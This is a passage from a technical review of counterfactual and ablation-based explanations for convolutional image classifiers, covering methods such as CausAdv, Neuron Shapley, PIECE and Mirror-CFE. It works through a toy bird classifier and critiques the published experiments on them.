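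Training is easier to justify when the head isn't linear. In the original VGG-16, which has a stack of dense layers, the points that a filter gains for the target depend on which units in those layers are active, so the formula holds only for edits too small to switch any unit on or off. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect the known results on how hard the search becomes in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time for a single linear unit, but is NP-complete for networks with ReLU layers, which means that probably no method is fast on every such network. They also prove that even a rough approximation is intractable in the worst case for networks with one hidden layer. Most of these proofs assume yes-or-no inputs, and Artelt and colleagues say that continuous inputs, such as activations,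 remain largely unexplored. The results also reveal little about typical cases, but they are a reason one might accept a trained network's quick guess when the head is deep.

Earlier layers raise a further difficulty, although Tariq and colleagues write that their method could find filters in any layer. The pooled activation is enough for the last layer because the head receives nothing else. A convolutional layer receives whole feature maps, so an edit to an earlier filter would have to specify where in the image to add activation as well as how much. Neither the explainer nor the linear programme specifies where.

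### Changing the label or reaching 99%

The smallest edit produces only a tie. The table shows what happens to the original three-class toy classifier as one adds more to the red eye.

| Added to the red eye | Blackbird | Cowbird | Warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.50 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 3.03 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| 3.80 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Reaching 99% confidence takes twice the smallest edit, and reaching 99.9% takes two and a half times the smallest edit. When only one other class is a serious rival, going from a tie to a probability of p requires an extra ln(p / (1 − p)) / D(k). This extra amount is the same for every photograph, so it reflects the chosen confidence and gives no information about the bird.

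The published edit must also have overshot by a wide margin. Before the edit, blackbird had 99.9% and cowbird was in third place, so cowbird's score was at least 7 points behind. To reach 99.9% itself, cowbird had to finish at least about 7 points ahead. If the original gap was close to 7 points, an edit about half the size might have changed the label.

The loss also makes this high confidence hard to explain. If the explainer has found the best possible amounts for an image and there is one rival class, adding slightly more to a raised filter lowers the cross-entropy by (1 − p_t) D(k) per unit and raises the penalty by λ. These changes cancel out when p_t = 1 − λ / D(k). For the toy classifier with λ = 1, that is a probability of only 67%, reached by adding 1.73. A probability of 99.9% would be optimal only if D(k) were about 1,000, which is an implausible weight difference. Extra rivals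 don't explain the high confidence either, because the formula then gives an upper limit on p_t, with D(k) taken for the rival that the filter disfavours most. Either the penalty was much weaker in the program than in the paper, as the reported MC losses also suggest, or the explainer added far more than the optimal amount for this photograph.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes strong from weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the closest point with another label, so every closer point keeps the original label. A weak counterfactual is any point with another label, and it guarantees nothing about the points around it. The 99.9% edit is weak in this sense. It shows that these additions are enough to change the class, but not that all or even most of them were necessary.

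A margin is still useful, because an edit that ends in an exact tie can fail after the slightest rounding. Few people would also accept an edit that reaches only a 50% probability of cowbird as an example of what the model classifies as a cowbird. Adding the desired lead to the right-hand side of each inequality builds the margin into the linear programme. An explanation could then give two amounts, one that changes the label and one that produces a confident prediction.

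### What additions can't express

In the toy classifier, switching off the red patch also changes the label from blackbird to cowbird. Blackbird falls from 8 points to 2 while cowbird stays at 3.5, which gives cowbird a probability of 69%. "It would have been a cowbird without the red patch" is as true as "it would have been a cowbird with a redder eye", and someone who knows birds might find it more natural. The MI explainer can't produce this explanation because it never adds a negative amount to a filter.

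Some classes can't be reached by additions. Suppose the fourth class were a crow instead of a vireo, with a constant of 2, a weight of 1 for the dark body and 0 for the rest. It would score 4 points on the blackbird photograph. No filter has a higher weight for the crow than for the blackbird, so no addition can close the 4-point gap between them. Lowering the red patch from 3 to 1 closes it exactly. In this classifier, the crow class describes a dark bird without special markings, and additions can't remove the blackbird's markings.

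The restriction matters in the misclassified photograph with 13 MI filters, where the most active MC filter, number 504, responds to branches in the background. Such branches are common in pictures of the warbler that the classifier predicted. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have been more likely to identify the bird correctly without them. This is a reasonable guess, but it comes from inspecting the MC filters. The MI filters can only identify features to add, such as a red spot on the wing, even if the branches were the main cause of the error.

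Dhurandhar and colleagues' pertinent negatives are one-sided in the same way, since they consist of strokes to add to a digit, and Tariq and colleagues describe that work's aim as similar to their own. The restriction to additions isn't difficult to remove for a linear head. One would let F(k) go as low as −g(k), so that no activation falls below zero, and penalise its absolute value. The problem would still be a linear programme, but the explainer would need to replace its final ReLU with another function.

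### Filters that respond to something missing

So far, raising the red-eye filter has meant that the bird should have a redder eye. This reading assumes that a filter responds to the presence of a feature. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that the assumption is often incomplete. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in a given image, if inserting the concept would lower the neuron's activation. (For a convolutional network, their neurons are the filters, and a concept is any family of image patterns with a common effect.)

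A network can build a filter that responds to a missing concept by giving a negative weight to an earlier filter that detects the concept, and adding positive input from something else that is active when the concept is missing. For example, a wing filter's total might be the strength of blue sheen minus the strength of red. On a photograph with a sheen of 2 and a red patch of 3, the total is −1, so ReLU sets the activation to zero. Either increasing the sheen to 5 or removing the red patch would raise the activation to 2. An MI explanation would only show that the activation should be higher by 2. Someone who had named the filter "blue sheen" would conclude that the bird should be bluer, even though removing the red patch would raise the activation by the same amount.

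To find out how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each filter most strongly and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the filter least. The chosen patches reduced activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 filters of VGG-19's last layer, and in 2,036 of 2,048 filters in ResNet-50. Some filters had a recognisable pattern. One responded to features of border collies and was inhibited by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

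These figures probably overstate the effect on a vector like g. Larger patches pushed the VGG-19 average below zero, so the measurements must come from before ReLU. In Tariq and colleagues' classifier, activations are non-negative before pooling, so an inhibiting patch can reduce a filter's activation to zero in one part of the image but can't subtract from its response elsewhere. A significant drop in activation also may not change the label. Hesse and colleagues tested this by pasting the eight patches that least activated the most important filter into images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The label changed in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But the patches could also contain evidence for other classes. When Hesse and colleagues allowed only reductions in activation, the label changed in 8.2% of cases against 3.5%, so inhibition alone changed few labels, though more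 than chance would explain.

The absence of a feature can matter much more when it predicts the class in the training data. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. With a standard correction, which penalises reliance on the patch as evidence for "benign", average accuracy was 77% on photographs without patches but only 17% on malignant lesions with a patch. The network still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the penalty also covered the patch's effect on the "malignant" score, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%.

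The usual way of naming filters hides this kind of dependence. Tariq and colleagues identify an MI filter from target-class images that activate it strongly, which are the images least likely to contain whatever inhibits it. The vector g hides it too, because a zero can mean either that the filter's pattern is absent or that something else suppressed the response. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the images that produce a filter's lowest values before ReLU. For filter 158, these would show whether a red wing patch suppresses the response to the blue tinge. If it does, raising filter 158 would indirectly indicate that the red patch should be absent, which the explainer can't indicate directly.

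## Finding the filters a decision depends on by switching them off

The MI explainer can only increase filter activations. Ablation instead involves switching a filter off, rerunning the rest of the network and comparing the two predictions. This is also a counterfactual test, because it shows whether the classifier would have predicted the same class with the filter off. It needs no second network, and for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 it takes only 512 runs of the classification head per photograph.

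Here is the test on the toy classifier and its photograph of a blackbird.

| Filter set to zero | Blackbird | Cowbird | Warbler | Change for blackbird (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% | |
| Red patch | 15.4% | 69.1% | 15.4% | −83.2 |
| Dark body | 97.1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | −1.5 |
| Red eye | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | +0.8 |
| Branches | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | +0.2 |

Only the red-patch filter changes the label when switched off, so in this simple sense the label depends on that filter alone. Lawyers and philosophers call this the but-for test, since the classifier would not have output "blackbird" but for that filter.

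### Two filters that do the same job

The but-for test fails when either of two causes is enough on its own. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose bank refuses her a mortgage. Her gender and her credit score are each enough for the refusal, so changing only one would not reverse it, and neither counts as responsible under the test.

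The same thing happens if we give the toy classifier a second red-patch filter with the same activation and weights as the first. Blackbird now scores 14 points instead of 8. Switching off either red filter leaves blackbird at 8, still ahead of cowbird's 3.5, so neither filter is necessary. Switching off both drops blackbird to 2, and cowbird wins. Testing only one filter at a time would therefore miss that the label depends on red.

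The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round this problem in *Causes and Explanations*. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) simplifies their definition. In this version, a set of variables, with the values they actually have, is an actual cause of an outcome if changing other variables could make the outcome depend on that set. The changes to the other variables are called the contingency. For the first red filter, the contingency is switching off the second. Blackbird still wins after that change, but its win now depends on the first filter, so the first filter counts as a cause.

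Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree, responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the number of changes in the smallest contingency that works. A filter that passes the but-for test needs no contingency and has a responsibility of 1. Each of the two red filters needs one change and gets 1/2. The dark-body filter gets 0. Blackbird wins with or without it as long as one red filter is on, and can't get ahead of cowbird once both are off, so no contingency makes the label depend on it. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes responsibility as a kind of "degree of necessity".

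Halpern later tightened the definition of a cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that under the modified definition, a contingency can only hold variables at the values they actually had, so nothing counts as a cause because of a situation that never arose. Both red filters were on, so neither is a cause by itself under this definition, but the pair is. *A Computationally Feasible Framework* describes blaming only the whole set as unsatisfying, because no single feature is then responsible, and dividing the blame evenly regardless of context as equally unsatisfying.

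Dividing responsibility evenly seems fair when the filters are exact duplicates, but it is less fair when one is stronger. If the second red filter had an activation of 1.5, it would contribute 3 points instead of 6. Either filter alone would still keep blackbird ahead, so both would still have a responsibility of 1/2, although the first supplies twice as much evidence. Responsibility depends on how many filters have to be changed, regardless of how much each contributes.

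In *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Debbi (2021) applied this theory to image classifiers with a method called CexCNN. It treats the network as a causal model and its filters as the possible causes of a decision. The method weights each filter by its responsibility, then projects the weights back onto the image to find the regions with the most "blame". The word here refers to a location in the picture, whereas in Chockler and Halpern's theory it means the expected responsibility, given uncertainty about the actual situation. Debbi tested CexCNN on several networks and datasets, and used it to compress networks by pruning the least important filters.

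Redundancy matters in pruning because a program that deleted every filter failing the but-for test would delete both red filters and lose the blackbird class. Their responsibility of 1/2 indicates that one of them has to stay. Finding responsibility takes a longer search, because VGG-16's last layer has 130,816 pairs of filters and about 22 million triples.

*Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) preceded CexCNN in building a causal model of a network and ranking a layer's filters by their counterfactual importance. *SUNY* (2023) objects that responsibility covers only half of a causal explanation, since it measures necessity but not sufficiency. This is correct, and the MC filters have the opposite gap because they address sufficiency but not necessity.

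### Sorting filters by the change in probability

A label either changes or doesn't, and in a network with hundreds of filters one filter will rarely change it. Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, therefore measures the change in probability. If P is the probability of the predicted class and P′ is its probability after the removal of one filter, the filter's counterfactual information is

CI = P − P′

A filter with a positive CI is called "causal", and every other filter is called "non-causal". In the toy classifier, the red patch (0.832) and the dark body (0.015) are causal, while the red eye and the branches are not.

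Debbi calls these filters actual causes, but the definition has no contingencies, so it is the but-for test with a finer scale. It has the same problem with duplicate filters. In the toy classifier, removing the only red filter lowers the probability of blackbird by 83 percentage points, but when there are two red filters, removing either one lowers it by only 1.3 points. Both still count as causes under the definition, but the most important pattern in the picture now looks minor.

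*CausAdv* aims to detect images to which an attacker has added an adversarial perturbation. The premise is that the label of such an image depends on the filters in an unusual way, so the image's CI values should be unusual for that class. For comparison, Debbi uses a prototype for each class, the image that the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. One test flags an image with few or no causal filters, and another flags an image whose CI values correlate poorly with the prototype's. The other two tests count the filters with a CI of exactly zero and compare the image's top causal filters with the prototype's.

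The experiments used VGG-16 on 6,000 ImageNet images and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, an image passed the correlation test if its predicted class was among the five whose prototypes correlated best with it. The table gives the share of images that failed, which for unaltered images is the false alarm rate.

| ImageNet images | Attack succeeded | Flagged as adversarial |
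|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | | 29.8% |
| FGSM, aimed at a chosen class | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| PGD, aimed at a chosen class | 92.6% | 85.8% |
| BIM, aimed at a chosen class | 93.2% | 100% |
| C&W, aimed at a chosen class | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Square, aimed at any wrong class | 57.5% | 66.0% |

The first column lists standard attack programs. A detector that raises a false alarm for three in ten ordinary images would be hard to use. The test that compares top filters did worse, passing only 1,400 of the 6,000 unaltered images when it compared an image's top three causal filters with the prototype's top ten.

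On CIFAR-10 the correlation test looks better, with false alarms for 10.1% of unaltered images and detection rates from 69.7% to 88.4%. But these detection rates count every altered image, including those on which the attack failed. The untargeted version of PGD fooled the classifier on only 10.5% of the images, while the test flagged 69.7%, so at least 59% were flagged although the attack had failed. The detector seems to respond to the pixel changes, which were large in this experiment, whether or not they misled the classifier. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

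Debbi also compares *CausAdv* with four existing defences, which score between 0% and 31% on the ImageNet attacks. Those scores appear to measure how often a defence recovered the correct label, which is harder than detecting an attack, so the comparison unfairly favours *CausAdv*.

Rounding in the softmax calculation may explain the perfect score against BIM. On ImageNet, every filter had a CI of zero for the images that BIM had altered, which Debbi reads as a complete absence of causal features. But BIM changes an image in many small steps, which can drive the wrong class's score far above the rest. Once a class leads by about 17 points, single-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. Removing a filter that contributes 2 points to a lead of 20 then leaves the computed probability unchanged, even though the filters together produce the whole lead. PGD images also lost nearly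 all their CI when Debbi doubled the permitted change to each pixel, which fits this explanation. Measuring the change in the score before softmax would show whether rounding is the cause.

### What counts as "off"

*CausAdv* describes its filters as "removed" without giving a replacement value. There are at least three ways to switch off a filter, and each tests something different.

The most common way to switch off a filter is to set its output to zero, as in the toy classifier. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does this by setting the filter's weights and bias to zero. In some networks, this doesn't keep the output at zero. Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the feature map and can turn a map of zeros into a map of some other constant.

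*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) instead fixes the filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. The filter then passes on no information about the current image, but the next layer still receives the filter's average output rather than zero. The test therefore shows what would happen if the filter had responded as it does on average, rather than if its pattern were absent.

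The two methods can have opposite effects. Setting the toy classifier's red-eye filter to zero widens blackbird's lead over cowbird. If the filter's average activation over all photographs were 1, the second method would replace its activation of 0.5 with 1 and cut the lead from 4.5 points to 3. For a filter that is inactive on most photographs, the average is close to zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

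A third option is to delete the filter from the network, along with the connections that carry its output to the next layer. *Dissecting deep models* (2026), a University of Huddersfield study, compares deletion with zeroing under the name "removal and zeroing-based explanation" (RZE). It tests both on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using medical images of brain tumours, prostatic hyperplasia and breast cancer, and judges them by fidelity, sparsity, robustness and how easily people can interpret the results. It finds that deletion can mislead because it may exaggerate or suppress features and change how the model behaves. Zeroing keeps the network's structure intact and gave more stable and interpretable explanations of class predictions.

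This result is surprising for a plain network. The next layer computes weighted sums, so an input of zero has the same effect as a missing input. In VGG-16 without batch normalisation, zeroing a filter and deleting it should therefore give identical predictions. Any difference has to come from something else in the procedure, such as retraining the network after the deletion or leaving a constant behind in a normalisation layer. Deletion is more complicated in ResNet-50 because shortcut connections add the outputs of different layers channel by channel, so one can't delete a channel from one layer without adjusting the others. The advice to prefer zeroing to deletion is sensible, but it doesn't help one choose between setting a filter's activations to zero and setting them to their average.

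### Small losses overall, large losses for one class

The ablations so far each concerned one photograph, but researchers have also switched off filters and measured accuracy over a whole test set, which led to a dispute about whether single filters matter. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues reported that filters that respond mainly to one class contribute little to a network's accuracy on new images. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, called this counterintuitive because people find these filters the easiest to interpret, though their own experiments supported it.

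Zhou and colleagues showed that switching off a filter can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy for particular classes. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to distinguish 365 kinds of place, and found a filter in its last convolutional layer that responds to beds. Switching it off reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Such losses barely affect the overall figure because a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Switching off another filter, which responds to waterfalls, reduced accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%.

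These were striking examples, but more than half of the filters in that layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10% when silenced individually. The worst result among 365 classes will always look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared the filters with a baseline. They rotated the layer's activations to obtain random mixtures of filters, then silenced one mixture at a time. Silencing a mixture did less damage to single classes than silencing a filter, so the specialisation belongs to the filters themselves.

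They also removed filters in groups, choosing at each step the filter whose removal would most reduce performance on a given class. On average, removing five filters reduced performance on that class by about 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random groups made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar pattern, with some units mattering to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none.

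Researchers can partly predict which class a filter serves without switching it off. Zhou and colleagues used measures such as how selectively a filter responds to each class, or how well it matches a concept that people have labelled. They correctly predicted which class would be most harmed by switching the filter off for 38% to 39% of filters. A random guess among the 365 classes would almost never be right. The concept measure comes from network dissection, a method that *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses to match units with objects in scene and image networks. Since the predictions were wrong for most filters, a filter's apparent meaning is often a poor guide to what depends on it.

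When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer during training, no filter was as important to any one class as before. The information had spread out over the layer, and far fewer filters matched a recognisable concept. Tariq and colleagues used dropout in their bird classifier, so switching off one filter at a time may well make important patterns look dispensable.

### Averaging over many subsets

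If the effect of removing a filter depends on which others are present, one can measure it in many different companies and take the average. This is the idea of the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. For a network with a set N of filters, Ghorbani and Zou define the value of filter i as

φ_i = (1/|N|) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|)

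Here S runs over all sets of filters that leave out i, V(S) is the network's performance with only the filters in S switched on, and C(|N| − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of size |S|. Equivalently, the formula gives the average rise in performance when filter i is switched on, taken over all orders in which the filters can be switched on one by one.

In the toy classifier with two red filters, let V be 1 if the label is "blackbird" and 0 otherwise. Whichever red filter is switched on first raises V from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the other filters have a value of 0. The responsibilities are the same in this example, but the two measures can differ. If a label needs both of two filters, each has a responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/2, because Shapley values must add up to a fixed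 total.

Averaging over subsets of filters would be unnecessary if V were the difference between two class scores for a single image and the head were linear. Each filter would then add the same amount to V whichever other filters were on, so its Shapley value would be its own term in the sum. The choice of subset matters when V is a label, a probability or an accuracy, or when the filters are farther from the output.

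Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to all 17,216 filters before the output layer of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They could not try every subset, so they sampled random orders for switching filters off, skipped the stages at which the network had too few filters to work, and concentrated on the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Switching off the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off twenty cut it to 8%. Switching off twenty random filters made no difference. More of the top 100 were in early layers, where losing a filter damages everything computed from its output, so a high value need not mean that a filter detects something characteristic of a class.

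To find class-specific filters, they used class recall as V and excluded the filters most important to the network as a whole. Removing the top ten filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, compared with 64% when they removed ten chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. For "zebra", one of the critical filters responds to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responds to the dumbbells and another to people with bare arms, who often appear in the same photographs.

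The method can also find harmful filters, which have negative values. In a network that identifies gender from faces, switching off the worst ones raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Ghorbani and Zou seem to have chosen the filters and measured the gain on the same set of faces, so the improvement on new faces may be smaller. In Inception-v3, switching off 16 filters reduced the success rate of one adversarial attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were off could still design a new attack.

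A further test suggests that redundancy has limits. Ghorbani and Zou trained a network with filter dropout, and it kept working after losing the lowest-valued filters, almost half of the total, but failed completely without the top 30.

### Whether the method names another class

None of these methods, as published, asks why the classifier chose one class instead of a particular other one.

| Method | What it measures | Over | Target class |
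|---|---|---|---|
| CexCNN | Responsibility for the decision | One image | None |
| *CausAdv* | Fall in the predicted class's probability | One image | None |
| Unit ablation (Zhou and colleagues) | Fall in accuracy, overall and per class | A test set | None |
| Neuron Shapley | Average contribution to a chosen score | A test set | None, but the score could include one |

The class that takes over after an ablation is a by-product. *CausAdv* comes closest to using it, since Debbi interprets a negative CI as a sign that the filter supports some other class, but the value doesn't indicate which one. In the toy classifier, the red eye and the branches both have negative CIs, though one supports cowbird and the other supports warbler.

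One can easily add a target class by recording the change in the predicted class's lead over the target instead of the change in its probability, or by looking for the smallest group of filters that, when switched off, make the classifier predict the target. The filters found then depend on the target. Switching off the red-patch filter is enough to turn the toy classifier's blackbird into a cowbird, but turning it into a warbler also requires switching off the dark-body filter, which leaves the branches in the background as the strongest remaining evidence.

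## Moving activations towards those of the other class

The smallest edit that changes a label takes its direction from the head's weights, so it can lead to activations that no photograph of the target class would produce. Another approach starts from the target class, using either the activations its images usually have or activations copied from one of those images. The resulting edit is usually larger than it needs to be to change the label, but it describes roughly what g would have been if the bird had been a cowbird.

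### Replacing what is unusual for the target class

*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) introduced PIECE, a method based on an idea from psychology. When people hear that Bill died in a car crash on an unusual route home, they tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route. They undo the unusual event and leave the ordinary ones alone. Similarly, PIECE finds the activations that would be unusual for the target class and replaces them with values typical of that class.

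This requires a statistical model of every feature in the last layer before the head, where a feature corresponds to one entry of g. Kenny and Keane take all the training images that the classifier assigns to the target class, including the ones it gets wrong, because they want to model what the network has learned. For feature i, θ_i is the share of these images in which the feature is active at all. They then fit a curve f_i to its strength in the images where it is active, choosing whichever of a normal, gamma or exponential distribution fits best. Together these form a hurdle model:

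p(x_i) = 1 − θ_i if x_i = 0, and θ_i f_i(x_i) if x_i > 0

The model treats zero separately because ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, which a smooth curve can't represent. If F_i(x_i) is the probability, under f_i, of a strength of at most x_i, then an activation counts as exceptional in any of four cases, with α = 0.05:

- The feature is inactive, although 1 − θ_i < α.
- The feature is active, although θ_i < α.
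- The feature is active but unusually weak: θ_i F_i(x_i) < α.
- The feature is active but unusually strong: (1 − θ_i) + θ_i F_i(x_i) > 1 − α.

PIECE replaces exceptional feature values with the values expected for the target class, but it also checks each feature's weight for that class. It raises a missing or weak feature only if the weight is positive, and lowers an unusually strong one only if the weight is negative. If a feature is active but rarely is for the target class, the algorithm as printed changes it regardless of the weight's sign.

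The table applies this to the toy classifier, with invented statistics for cowbird photographs. The red patch is given a tiny negative weight for cowbird, because PIECE ignores features with a weight of exactly zero.

| Filter | Activation in the blackbird photograph | Share of cowbird photographs where it is active | Average when active | Activation after PIECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 3 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
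| Dark body | 2 | 100% | 2.2 | 2 |
| Red eye | 0.5 | 98% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Branches | 1 | 60% | 1.2 | 1 |

Cowbird now scores 9.5, blackbird 4 and warbler 2, so softmax over the three classes gives cowbird a probability of 99.5%. The activations changed by 4 units in total, while the smallest additive edit needs only 1.5. But PIECE's choice of filters depends on the photograph. If the red-eye activation had been 1.5, which might be normal for a cowbird, PIECE would have changed only the red-patch activation, and that would have been enough to change the label. The smallest additive edit would still have raised the red-eye activation.

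The example also shows a flaw in how PIECE chooses the new values. Kenny and Keane define a feature's expected value by the curve f_i, so it is the average over only the images in which the feature is active. PIECE therefore sets the red patch to 1, although zero would be more typical because 98% of cowbird photographs have no red patch.

The 5% threshold is also lenient when a layer has hundreds of features. If a filter is always active, its activation in an ordinary image of the target class has a 5% chance of counting as unusually weak and a 5% chance of counting as unusually strong. With 512 such filters, PIECE would flag about 51 in a typical photograph of a cowbird, and would change about half of those if positive and negative weights were equally common. Some of the features it changes in a blackbird must therefore be false alarms. PIECE also models each feature separately, so it may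 accept a combination of values that are each normal but never occur together.

The rule doesn't guarantee a new label, because it uses the weight for the target class but not the weight for the source class. Kenny and Keane report that PIECE nevertheless always reached the target class. They chose this class automatically. For a misclassified image it was the correct class, and for any other image it was the first new class that the classifier predicted as they moved the image away from its original label.

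To turn the edited features into a picture, PIECE uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from the same training images to convert a list of random numbers z into a realistic image G(z). PIECE searches for

z′ = argmin_z ‖C(G(z)) − x′‖²

where C stands for the classifier's layers up to the head and x′ for the edited features. It then shows G(z′). The GAN may not be able to produce an image with exactly the features x′, so the picture's features can differ from the edited ones.

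### Tests of PIECE on digits and small photographs

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 163 handwritten digits from MNIST, including all 41 that their classifier got wrong, and on 60 photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared it with two searches over the GAN's inputs that stop as soon as the label changes. On the digits, they also compared it with Proto-CF, which steers its search towards a typical example of the target class, and with Dhurandhar and colleagues' pertinent negatives.

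| Measure | PIECE, digits | Other methods, digits | PIECE, photographs | Other methods, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability over 1,000 runs with dropout (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Distance to the nearest training image in feature space (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.99 to 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.48 to 1.50 |
| Reconstruction error under a model of the target class, relative to a model of the source class (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.91 to 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.17 to 1.21 |
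| Usefulness as training data, relative to real digits (higher is better) | 69% | 35% to 44% | | |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in reconstruction error on photographs. Proto-CF found no counterfactual for 20 of the digits, and Dhurandhar and colleagues' method found none for 25.

The large gap in probability is partly a result of the design. A search that stops at the decision boundary ends with a probability near 50%, whereas PIECE changes every exceptional feature that meets its conditions, even after the label has changed. Letting the other searches continue to the same probability would have made the comparison fairer. The tests support the claim that PIECE's images are plausible, but they don't show whether its edits are small, because the measures in the table cover only how typical the new image is, not how far it is from the original.

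PIECE changes the most improbable features first. If it stops just before the label changes, the result is a semi-factual, an explanation that begins with "even if". In one example, a 9 has such an open loop that it looks rather like a 4, but the network still labels it 9. Kenny and Keane consider a semi-factual better if the image has changed more. On 60 digits, PIECE's semi-factuals changed the pixels significantly more than those from the two GAN searches.

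### Reflecting the activations across the boundary

Mirror-CFE, the method that *Looking in the mirror* proposes, needs no statistics about the target class. It treats the boundary between the source and target classes as a mirror and reflects g in it. If G is the source class's lead and D(k) = W(k,t) − W(k,s), as before, then the new activations are

g′(k) = g(k) + 2τ G D(k) / Σ_j D(j)²

where τ runs from 0 to 1. At τ = 0.5 the two classes tie. At τ = 1 the target class leads by G, the same margin by which it was losing. Values in between give a series of steps that one can show as an animation.

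The formula above corrects the one in *Looking in the mirror*, which divides by the length of D instead of its square. With the original formula, the step at τ = 0.5 reaches the boundary only if D has a length of 1. In the toy classifier, where D has a length of 3.6, that step would be 3.6 times too long.

For the blackbird photograph, the full reflection lowers the red patch from 3 to 1.62 and raises the red eye from 0.5 to 2.58. Blackbird then scores 5.2 and cowbird 9.7, which gives cowbird a probability of 98.9%. The new activations are close to PIECE's only because of the numbers in this example. The direction of the reflection depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every photograph of this pair of classes. The reflection changes every filter whose weights differ between the two classes. If a filter favours the source class but is inactive in the photograph, its activation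 ends up below zero, which ReLU rules out for a real image.

*Looking in the mirror* includes a t-SNE plot in which the reflected vectors lie among those of the target class. The plot is only weak evidence that the vectors are realistic, because t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two.

A reflection can also give a third class the highest score, as raising the red-eye activation did for the red-eyed vireo. For classifiers with many classes, Mirror-CFE searches for a vector that swaps the scores of the source and target classes and leaves the other scores unchanged. With a linear head, this vector can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The main experiments avoid the issue by considering two classes at a time.

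Mirror-CFE is mostly concerned with training a decoder that turns the edited vectors into images. The classifier supplies the features and stays frozen, while the decoder is trained to produce realistic images, to reconstruct real photographs, and to make new images to which the classifier assigns the intended probabilities. Adding a penalty on pixel changes led the decoder to produce adversarial images, so the final version uses a "triangulation loss" instead. This loss takes the new image's distance from a target-class image and its distance from the source image, and requires their ratio to be about the same in pixel space as in feature space.

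Pooling discards locations and fine detail, so for larger images the decoder also receives feature maps from earlier layers. If these maps are left unedited, the decoder can copy the source image, and only 3% of the results on photographs of faces had the target label. The full version edits the maps before passing them to the decoder, and only in regions that matter for either class, which raised the figure to 94%.

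The experiments used ResNet classifiers on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Blood-MNIST (microscope images of blood cells) and CelebA-HQ (faces, with the mouth closed or slightly open). For each series, the table takes the first image that received the target label and compares it with the results of C3LT, which learns to transform the inputs of an image generator. The columns for blurred images show how many images kept their label after a blur that should remove adversarial noise.

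| Dataset | Mirror-CFE, target label | Mirror-CFE, after blurring | C3LT, target label | C3LT, after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99% | 100% | 79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 99% | 100% | 87% |
| Blood-MNIST | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CelebA-HQ | 94% | 87% | 100% | 81% |

Mirror-CFE's images also stayed closer to the originals than C3LT's, and on the three smaller datasets the target class's probability was on average within 3 percentage points of the intended value. However, the blur test appears to miss some adversarial changes. Nearly all images in the Fashion-MNIST and blood-cell datasets survived blurring, yet *Looking in the mirror* describes most of its Fashion-MNIST examples, and its blood-cell example, as adversarial at the first change of label. The changes became visible only further along the series. The image nearest the boundary may therefore be the least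 helpful to a person trying to see what separates two classes.

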